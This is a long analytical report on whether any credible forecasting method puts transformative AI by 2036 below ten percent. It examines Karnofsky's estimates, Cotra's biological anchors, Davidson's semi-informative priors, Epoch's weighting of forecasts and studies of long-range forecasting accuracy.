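# Does any credible forecasting method put transformative AI by the mid-2030s below ten percent?

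## Open Philanthropy's 2021 claim and the terms needed to test it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI has done that yet, so forecasters have no past cases to count. They still make forecasts because foundations, governments and companies have to decide now how much money and attention to give transformative AI. Forecasters have polled AI researchers, projected the price of computing power, extrapolated economic growth and looked at how long other ambitious research programmes took, and their estimates for the mid-2030s differ widely.

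One of these forecasts came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In *AI Timelines*, published in September 2021, its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He was writing for himself on his own blog, though most of his evidence came from the foundation's technical reports. Colleagues may have expected it a little sooner. A participant in a later forum discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, who claimed some non-public knowledge of the foundation, said its median as of 2020 was roughly 30 years, meaning a 50% chance by about 2050.

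Karnofsky acknowledged that no expert consensus actively supported "at least 10% by 2036". He thought that nobody forecast transformative AI professionally, and that people who build AI systems are no more the natural authority on the subject than oil companies are on climate change.

### The forerunner of 2016

The 10% estimate predates the evidence later presented with it. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which is where the 2036 deadline comes from. He was fairly sure, though not highly sure, that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of 10% or higher, and highly sure that it would produce one of 1% or higher. He wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of the foundation's areas, but would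 not have ranked so high.

In 2016 he relied mainly on conversations. Three friends who worked in machine learning, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not yet do. The list did not look very long. Many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Overall, the subjective odds of the people working on the list came to 10% or more. He gave less weight to surveys. In the one he thought most useful, run by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, leading researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). He suspected that most of them had answered without much thought.

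Karnofsky also said he would have gone below 10% if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, his advisers had given lower odds, the dates in the surveys had been later, or hardware had still been decades short of the brain's processing power. As things stood, he could identify "no solid justification" for a figure under 10%. He gave 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years, so he was not assigning 10% to everything he could not rule out. He was more open about a hunch than forecasters usually are, but the conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect outsiders to find the case very convincing.

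### The table of 2021

The technical reports were meant to give outsiders something to criticize. By 2021 there were enough of them for Karnofsky to summarize the case in one table with two parts. The division between the parts matters a good deal in determining who puts the probability below ten percent.

Two entries in the first part are direct estimates. One draws on a survey of 352 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, which included a question about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky took a 20% chance by 2036 from the survey and noted that a differently worded question had produced far later dates. The other entry is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, a projection of when someone could afford to train an AI model on the scale of the human brain. In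 *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on Cotra's method, Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative and said that his own best guesses resembled it. Forecasters would call Cotra's approach an inside view because it models the causes of progress, mainly computing power, whereas an outside view relies on the record of comparable cases.

The second part of the table is for readers who find the idea too wild to need refuting. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a companion post on the burden of proof, Karnofsky argued that such readers usually have some simple outside view in mind. For example, most founders who say they are building the next Google are wrong, so the next one probably is too. He went through several simple views and asked how low a starting probability each supports. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which use little beyond how long and how hard people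 have tried to build AI without success, gave a best guess of 8% by 2036. The growth models concern explosive growth, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year.

| Angle | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Use in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% | estimate |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% | estimate |
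| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% | burden of proof |
| Growth models | no figure | extrapolated history reaches explosive growth in 2043–2065 | explosive growth and stagnation both plausible | burden of proof |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds | |

Two other rows of the original table give no probability for a specific date. One addresses the objection that any given century is unlikely to be the most important in history, and the other addresses the objection that AI has a long record of hype.

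So one of the inputs to "more than 10%" was itself below ten percent. Karnofsky acknowledged that the semi-informative figures were lower than his own, "but not much lower". In a March 2022 email, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, he explained that such angles serve to rebut the idea of a giant burden of proof. The 8% is a starting estimate, made before considering what AI systems can do.

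Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how strong the evidence must be to raise an estimate to 10%. Moving from 8% (odds of 8 to 92) to 10% (odds of 10 to 90) requires evidence about 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. That is weak evidence, and it would be surprising if machine learning as a whole did not provide that much in one direction or the other. But Davidson's range ran from 1% to 18%, and someone who starts at 1% needs much stronger evidence, eleven times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

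The growth models give little support to the 2036 figure, though their place in the table might suggest more. They were meant to weaken the objection that the world economy never changes that fast, and they may well do so for forecasts over a whole century. But Karnofsky conceded that the steady growth of recent times made him sceptical of very imminent forecasts in particular, naming 2036 and earlier. Even the fastest extrapolation does not reach explosive growth before 2043.

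Karnofsky did not use a formula to get from the rows to the conclusion. He gave no weights, and a rule for combining the rows would have had to specify how to treat those without a probability. If "more than 10%" is read as exactly 10%, the three rows with probabilities give 20%, 10% and 8%, which average a little under 13%. Davidson's semi-informative priors, which give the 8%, would need more than 70% of the weight to bring the average below 10%, assuming the survey and Cotra's anchors model share the rest equally. The conclusion is not fragile in that sense, though it depends heavily on giving the survey and Cotra's model at least as much weight as Davidson's.

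"More than 10%" is a lower bound. Karnofsky wrote in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he could sympathise with someone who said 40 or 50% by 2036, but had a hard time seeing where anyone below 10% or above 50% was coming from. He supported the lower bound by pointing to scenarios in which enough affordable computing power exists by 2036, and to a possible loop in which profitable AI attracts investment that improves AI further. He resisted going above 50% because he thought every scenario in which transformative AI arrives by 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right. Some tasks might take too much computation to learn, and 15 years might be too short to assemble the training data for others.

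### The red-teaming exercise of 2022

In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Grilo and Holm (2022) deliberately looked for weak points in Karnofsky's claim, as entrants in a challenge set up by the organisation Training for Good. They first checked whether he had read the reports correctly. Only three of the nine pieces behind the table gave probabilities for specific dates, so they compared numbers only for those three. For 2036, they found 25% in the researchers' survey, where Karnofsky had about 20%; 18% in Cotra's report, where he had "more than 10%"; and 8% in Davidson's report, the same as his figure. They counted this as agreement, though if Karnofsky's figures were off, they were too low.

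Cotra, a forecaster at Open Philanthropy, gave 18% as her best guess for the probability of transformative AI by 2036, but she considered anything from about 2% to about 45% potentially defensible. She was using the method Karnofsky trusted most, and her range included probabilities well under ten percent.

Grilo and Holm next tried to supply the missing formula. They fitted smooth probability curves of two mathematical shapes to each of the three forecasts' figures for 2036 and 2100, then pooled the curves. One pooling method, a weighted average, gave a probability of 19% by 2036. It used weights of about 65% for the anchors, 30% for the survey and 5% for the semi-informative priors, which they derived from how spread out each curve was.

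Another of their rules treats the three forecasts as measurements of one unknown date, each with an independent error. Combining them this way produces a curve narrower than any of the originals, and a narrow curve centred on a late date gives little probability to the early years. In one of the two shapes, the result was 8%. The forecasters share much of their evidence, so independent errors are a poor assumption and the 19% is the better of the two results. Still, two respectable formulas gave results on opposite sides of ten percent from the same numbers, so applying a formula doesn't settle the matter.

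Across all their curves, the probability for 2036 ran from 8% to 25%, which they judged consistent with "more than 10%". Strictly, the 8% figure is too low. But they offered the curves only as a sense check, and the curves serve that purpose because most of the values lie between 18% and 25%.

They judged the reviewers favourably but said that they had looked only at who the reviewers were and had not analysed the reviews. Machine learning researchers, including Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, had reviewed the biological anchors. They listed the philosopher Alan Hájek and the computer scientist Joe Halpern as reviewers of the semi-informative priors. Their list for that report also includes several growth economists, though Karnofsky's account suggests that these belong with the report on explosive growth. The study of the brain's computing power behind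 Cotra's model had no published reviews, but they found notes of 23 conversations with experts in neuroscience and other fields. The extrapolation of economic history and the study of past AI forecasts had not been reviewed. Neither gives a probability for 2036.

Grilo and Holm objected that Karnofsky had defined transformative AI too loosely for anyone to check the forecast against events, and they asked for a list of criteria or a single stated condition. They also said he had not explained how he got from his sources to his numbers, or how much weight he gave each source. Six of the nine sources came from Open Philanthropy, as he had disclosed, and they suggested outside ones, including forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. They wondered whether a language barrier had hidden Chinese research on the subject. These criticisms did not lead them to a different forecast, but they noted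 that his was, if anything, late. On the day he posted his median of 2060, the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence was 2055, and by late May 2022 it had moved up to 2040.

The review showed that Karnofsky had represented his sources fairly and that his conclusion followed from them reasonably well. It did not show that the sources themselves were sound, and the reviewers' credentials are only weak evidence that they were.

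### What would count as arrival

The complaint about definitions matters for the figures below ten percent because the forecasts in the table are not all about the same event.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in two ways in 2016. The short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the longer one, a system qualifies if it meets any condition on a list. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at a cost in the same range as a human's. Or it could drive the transition itself, as a technology of surveillance or warfare. By 2021 he was using a looser phrase, AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". *Forecasting Transformative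 AI, Part 1* tied that phrase to PASTA, his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

The size of this change is easy to underrate. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people took the foundation to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He plotted six measures of human power and well-being over recorded history. In his chart, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He added that the foundation did not necessarily expect a change of that size to be complete by 2036, but saw a decent chance that it would be more or less locked in by then.

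Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is instead defined by what a system can do, whatever its effects on the world. It is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. *High-level machine intelligence*, the term used in surveys of AI researchers, sets a similar test but requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that such terms focus most of the concern on systems that resemble humans or are sufficiently general. A system could fail both tests and still transform the world. In 2016, Karnofsky gave the example of AI that can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as the Industrial Revolution did, but lacks many other human abilities.

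Davidson's 8% is the probability of AGI that costs no more than a human. If AGI would bring a transformation, and a transformation could also come without AGI, then transformative AI is more probable than AGI by any given date. Karnofsky noted in a footnote that all the probabilities in his table refer to something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA. He did not think the difference was major. Grilo and Holm accepted most of this but wanted a reason to think the difference was not major. They were right to want one, because a modest chance of transformation without full AGI would be enough to raise 8% to 10%.

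Some definitions also make transformative AI later and less probable than AGI. Cotra required AI that would raise the growth of the world economy to 20 or 30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Other forecasters require the growth itself to appear in economic statistics. AGI could exist for years before that happened, because regulation or the time needed to build factories could hold growth back. A forecaster who requires measured growth may therefore give a much lower probability than one who requires only a capable machine, without the two disagreeing.

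### Probabilities with a deadline

"Ten percent by 2036" is a cumulative probability: it covers arrival in any year up to and including 2036. Behind it lies a hazard rate for each year, which is the probability that the event happens in that year if it has not happened before. When the hazard rate has the same value *h* every year, the cumulative probability over *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

because (1 − h)^n is the chance of getting through all *n* years without the event.

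Suppose a forecaster in late 2021 gave transformative AI exactly a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years and assumed a constant hazard. Solving for *h* gives about 0.7% a year. In late 2026 transformative AI has not arrived and about ten years remain, so the cumulative probability is now 6.8%. Subtraction gives the same figure. The first five years accounted for 3.45 of the original 10 percentage points, and dividing the remaining 6.55 by the 96.55% chance of no arrival in those years gives 6.8%. The estimate falls even though the forecaster has learned nothing about AI except that it has not yet transformed the world.

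Real forecasters seldom hold the hazard constant. One who expected computing power to become adequate only around 2030 might have assigned just one of the ten percentage points to the first five years. Once those years have passed without transformative AI, the remaining probability is 9/99, or 9.1%, only slightly below the original 10%. Five years of AI research also provide evidence that can raise or lower the hazard for the coming decade. A forecaster who says 10% today and assumes a constant hazard must put it at about 1.05% a year, one and a half times the rate the same forecast implied in 2021. A 2021 figure therefore has to be converted before it can be compared with one from 2026, and the conversion depends on how the forecaster spread the probability over the years.

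Karnofsky's two estimates show the same effect. In 2016 he put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10%, and in 2021 he put it at more than 10%. At a constant hazard rate, a 10% chance over the 20 years from 2016 would have fallen to 7.6% over the 15 years left in 2021. If both were point estimates, repeating 10% in 2021 would have raised the forecast by about a third. But both were lower bounds, so his actual estimate may have been further above 10% in 2016 than in 2021.

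This report compares methods by the probability, as of late 2026, that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036. Some forecasts stop at the end of 2035. Comparisons that use them need to mention the missing year, because it alone can determine whether a forecast falls below 10%. A constant annual hazard that gives a 10% probability over ten years gives 9.0% over nine.

One credible method that gives a probability below ten percent is enough to answer the title question yes. That would be a limited finding, because one defensible method could give 7% while five better ones gave 30%, and someone deciding how to spend money would want to weigh all six. But it would contradict Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that a figure below ten percent had no solid justification, and in 2021 that he had little sympathy for anyone who went lower. The obvious first candidate is Davidson's 8%, which comes from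 Karnofsky's own table. It qualifies only if a forecast can be credible while deliberately ignoring almost everything known about AI.

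## What makes a forecasting method credible

Forecasters and their critics examine how a forecast was made, because they can't tell from the number alone whether leaving out evidence was a flaw or a sensible precaution. They developed most of their tests of credibility on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years, so the tests need some adapting for a question about 2036.

### The usual tests

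The most direct test of a forecasting method is its record on questions that have already resolved. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A method fails if its past forecasts did no better than a simple rule such as "nothing will change", or if events have contradicted an assumption behind its answer. For example, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. This test can't yet judge a method if none of its forecasts have come due.

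A forecast must also define its event clearly enough that informed people who agree on all the facts would agree on whether it had happened. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 prediction that automation would extend to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would count.

Transformative AI is hard to define in a way that lets anyone check a forecast of it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord named some milestones for it, such as AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. A commenter objected that nobody could measure these. Ord replied that with a crisp definition, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast would depend on how hard the last few jobs are to replace,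 and that this difficulty hardly matters. One solution is to name judges in advance. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question about a fringe energy technology that named two people to decide the outcome and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed.

Internal consistency is easier to check. A longer period cannot have a lower probability than a shorter one, and two descriptions of nearly the same event should get similar dates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2079, even though occupations are bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out. A large gap that nobody can explain is a failure of consistency, at least for anyone relying on the exact dates.

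Most methods also depend on inputs that nobody knows well. Suppose a method gives 7%, but another plausible value for one input raises that to 20%. Unless there is some reason to prefer the first value, the method has not established that the probability is below 10%.

Outside review requires authors to publish enough of their working for others to find mistakes. A method fails if outsiders can't reconstruct how the author reached the number, or if the author doesn't correct an error that reviewers found and that changes the answer.

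Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence when the forecasters have read one another. Karnofsky relied heavily on Cotra's report, so his estimate and hers are not two independent findings. Another commenter on Ord's essay usually states probabilities close to their own view before adjusting for other people's forecasts, because forecasters who defer to one another's published numbers can end up deferring in a circle. A forecast that only repeats others adds no evidence, though it may well be correct.

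### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts are at ranges of ten years or more. He found a few studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, but all of them had serious limitations. The original forecasts were often vague and rarely included how confident the forecaster was. There was also seldom a simple rule to compare them with, and without one a forecaster can get a good record by predicting easy things. Open Philanthropy paid for a new study, but its researchers treated every forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen, so they judged some forecasts oddly. Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from past exercises about whether long-range forecasting works.

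Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. But most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead. In an unpublished chart that Muehlhauser reproduced, regular forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, the project's most accurate participants, did substantially better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they can forecast ten years ahead. Tetlock had written in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

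Tetlock later published data that soften this. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change. The paper compared specialists with well-educated generalists and with two simple rules. One rule always predicted no change. The other gave every case the frequency with which the event actually occurred, which nobody could have known at the time.

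| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Actual frequency for every case | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

So people had some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. But specialists in borders had no advantage over generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this difference arose because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas no comparable science exists for secession.

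The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers chose slow-moving questions that forecasters had a fair chance of answering well. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone can tell a 3% chance from an 8% one, and the argument about transformative AI by 2036 is partly about differences of that size.

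The question of when transformative AI will arrive resembles both kinds. Forecasters can count computing power, much as inspectors can count centrifuges. But nobody knows how much computing power transformative AI needs, whereas physicists in 1997 knew how much enriched uranium a bomb needs.

The study also found that most participants who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave it too low a chance over 10 and 25 years, given how the same yearly risk accumulates. Someone who extends a five-year AI forecast to ten years by intuition may therefore end up too low.

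### How Epoch weighted the forecasts in 2023

In 2023, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed ten timeline forecasts and asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each. It separated explicit models, which it saw roughly as starting estimates, from judgments, which it saw roughly as the overall opinions of individuals or groups after considering everything else. Staff rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and how likely the forecaster behind each judgment was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch scaled the ratings to add up to one within each class and averaged them across staff.

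Besides Cotra's and Davidson's reports, the models included one that treats AI as the next great shift in economic growth, one that counts research insights, and one that estimates when a whole human brain will be emulated. The judgments came from Samotsvety (a team of successful forecasters), Metaculus, Cotra, Karnofsky and a 2022 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts.

| Forecast | Class | By 2030 | By 2050 | Weight |
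|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | model | 8% | 47% | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | model | 6% | 11% | 0.28 |
| Shifts in economic growth | model | 3% | 8% | 0.16 |
| Research insights | model | 4% | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | model | 1% | 25% | 0.03 |
| Models combined | | 8% | 27% | |
| Samotsvety | judgment | 28% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | judgment | 29% | 63% | 0.23 |
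| Cotra's own view | judgment | 15% | 60% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's own view | judgment | 24% | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | judgment | 12% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Judgments combined | | 25% | 57% | |

The staff rated Cotra's model highest among the models and Samotsvety's forecast highest among the judgments. The combined models reached a ten percent probability of transformative AI in 2032, and the combined judgments reached it in 2025. As of 2023, however, four of the five individual models put the probability by 2036 below ten percent and did not reach ten percent until the 2040s or later. The fifth, Cotra's, had half the weight in the combined model forecast.

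The staff's weights for Cotra's model ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Epoch gave no figures for 2036, but a rough interpolation using Cotra's 18% and Davidson's 8% gives about 12% with the average weights. It gives about 8% with the weights of the person who trusted Cotra's model least, and more than 10% with the weights of each of the other seven people.

These numbers need careful handling, partly because the forecasts define the event differently, as Epoch warned. Making the weights add up to one presumes that one of the five models is right, but all five could be wrong. Epoch also filled gaps by fitting smooth curves, sometimes with strange results. For example, Karnofsky's 24% by 2030 comes from a curve fitted to his figures for 2060 and 2100 but not to his forecast for 2036. The combined 8% for 2030 equals the highest of the five models' figures, although their weighted average is about 6%.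 The weights record what eight well-informed people trusted in 2023, and several of the forecasters have changed their minds since.

### Forecasting an event with no precedent

No method has a record on transformative AI, which can arrive only once. Tetlock's study shows how little one such question reveals about forecasters' accuracy. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other participants put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better score. But that outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely with a true chance of 5% as with one of 13%, so it barely favours the specialists. The absence of transformative AI so far gives similarly weak support to forecasters who gave it low probabilities.

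We therefore have to judge a method by its record on nearer-term questions, such as whether it correctly predicted the growth of computing power or the date of some lesser AI ability. A good record on those is some evidence of credibility. Tetlock's nuclear specialists were more accurate than non-specialists when forecasting five years ahead, and their accuracy declined more slowly over longer periods. But as 80,000 Hours notes, skill at forecasting current events may not carry over to something radically new.

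In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction caused by AI deserve little weight in public policy. They argue that to persuade a sceptic, a forecaster has to count similar past cases, reason from a trusted theory or point to a personal record. For extinction by AI they find no similar cases, no theory as good as the physics of asteroid impacts, and no relevant record. A superb record on elections, for example, would not persuade people to prepare for an alien landing. They accept that companies and other private decision makers may find these probabilities helpful. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied from her experience at Metaculus that probabilities for unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy too.

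Only part of their argument applies to the date of transformative AI. They are right that theories linking AI to the brain's computing power are far shakier than asteroid physics. They also argue that no realistic record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. Catching someone who never goes below 1% might take a hundred million resolved questions. But the dispute about 2036 concerns larger probabilities, which take far fewer questions to test. On a hundred independent questions where the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who says 5% beats one who says 15% about 97% of the time under logarithmic scoring, one of the rules they consider. Nobody has a hundred comparable ten-year questions about AI, though. And if all these forecasts deserve little weight, that includes the low ones, so the argument doesn't support a figure below ten percent.

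Others conclude almost the opposite, that ignorance rules out a very low probability. Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date, so people should spread their probability widely. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. If that leaves 10% on each side, his probability reaches ten percent by 2029. One mistake listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

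The argument works against extremely low probabilities. If the yearly chance is constant, a 1% probability over ten years implies a median wait of nearly 700 years, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. But 5% implies about 135 years and 8% about 83, and neither requires much confidence. Any median wait longer than about 66 years puts the probability over the next ten years below 10%. Ord's range has to come partly from evidence about AI, because ignorance does not determine how widely to spread the probability. Without that evidence, the same reasoning would give a sizeable probability to the aliens.

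### Why the standard has to come first

Someone who already knows the figures can choose a reasonable-sounding standard that produces the answer they want. For example, requiring a forecast to use evidence about current AI systems excludes Davidson's 8%, while ruling out forecasts that depend on guesses about the human brain excludes Cotra's 18%.

Tetlock and colleagues saw the same problem in the dispute over long-range forecasting, where each side could explain away any result. They proposed that opponents design studies together and state beforehand what they expect and how far each result would change their minds. For example, sceptics might predict that expertise makes no difference beyond five years, with a standardised effect size within 0.1 of zero. The 0.4 found for the nuclear specialists would then count strongly against their view.

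The main AI forecasts have been public for years, so anyone choosing a standard of credibility already has some idea which forecasts it will favour. The standard should therefore ask the same of high forecasts as of low ones. A method is credible if people could recognise the event it forecasts, its probabilities are consistent, its authors have published their working, and no prediction that can already be checked has undermined an assumption behind its figure for 2036. It does not need a ten-year record on AI, because no method has one. If the author can defend the inputs behind its best estimate, that estimate determines which side of ten percent the method falls on, and its range shows how firm that result is. Outside review and independence affect how much weight the method deserves. A model that deliberately leaves out evidence can meet this standard as a starting estimate, but its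 figure becomes a forecast only after someone has considered the omitted evidence.

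## Semi-informative priors: a forecast from the history of trying

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) deliberately ignored most of the evidence about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly update on how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether they have built AGI. He asked what probability of AGI by the end of 2036 this person should have given at the start of 2021. His answer was 8%, the figure in Karnofsky's table, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

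A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at a particular body of evidence. Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, called his "semi-informative" because it draws on the general history of technology but not on the methods or achievements of AI research. His definition of AGI includes both a single program and several programs working together.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

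The calculation starts from a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely at the outset. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one sunrise and one failure before the first day.

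Each year of AI research counts as a trial, and every one so far has failed to produce AGI. The field began at Dartmouth in 1956, which makes 64 failed years by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving in the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on how long each trial lasts. The ten-year figure becomes 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

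His repair was to keep the trials but choose a more sensible starting estimate. After n failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1 / (γ + n/α)

Here p is the unknown chance that any single trial produces AGI, and E(p) is the forecaster's current estimate of it. γ is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, which is the chance the forecaster would have given to success on the first trial. If that was 1/300, γ is 300. α is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case with γ = 2 and α = 1.

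Davidson chose α by asking how far an estimate should reasonably fall after repeated failures. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1/100 chance of success per trial and then sees 50 failures. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls to 1/600, even though 50 failures in a row wouldn't be very surprising at the original odds. With α = 10, it barely changes, falling to 1/105. With α = 1, it falls to 1/150, which Davidson found about right. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

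To cover several years, the formula has to be applied once for each year. With α = 1, most of the terms cancel when the yearly chances of failure are multiplied together. The probability of at least one success in the next m trials is

P = m / (γ + n + m − 1)

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and Davidson estimated it from reference classes, or sets of comparable cases. The one he found most informative consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, 50% within 50 years, gives 1/50.

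The other classes mostly set upper limits. If scientists are now pursuing ten transformative technologies, and on average fewer than half a technology should arrive per decade, the first-trial probability should be below about 1/100. If history contains two developments on the scale of AGI, the probability should be below about 1/130. Davidson also used data from the research group AI Impacts on notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 of them a year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

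He had no formula for combining these. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and called all the arguments "fairly weak". Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first trial as 4%, which is the calendar-year version's result for the whole period to 2036.

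### The calendar-year version, then and now

Each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, which makes 64, and the years from 2021 to 2036 add 16 more trials. With γ = 300, the probability of success by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. With γ = 100, it is 16/179, or 8.9%. Both match Davidson's published figures.

By the end of 2026, six of those 16 trials will have failed too, leaving ten trials after 70 failures. The failed and remaining trials still add up to 80, so the denominator stays at 379 and the probability is 10/379, or 2.6%. With γ = 100, it is 5.6%.

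Seventy years of failure lower the estimated yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. The probability is low mainly because the forecaster expected, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take centuries. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 puts the original median at 299 years, around 2255. Davidson likewise concluded that "we have been trying for ages" can't alone justify a probability below about 5%, which has to come mostly from thinking in 1956 that AGI would be very hard.

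### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which tens of thousands of people work on AI is very different from one in which a hundred do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Under this definition, a fast-growing field gets more trials each year than a slow-growing one. He took 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research and development from 1930 to 2014, as typical for a research field. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades. At that rate, AI gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field, and the central estimate rises from 4.2% to 7.9%.

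Growth in the number of trials adds failures before 2020, which lower the forecast, and chances afterwards, which raise it. If AI research keeps growing by 11% a year, the researcher-year version gives a probability of about 5.0% for the ten years after 2026.

The third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run to date. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumed that doubling total research effort helps as much as doubling training compute five times. He based this loosely on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance 44-fold, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled.

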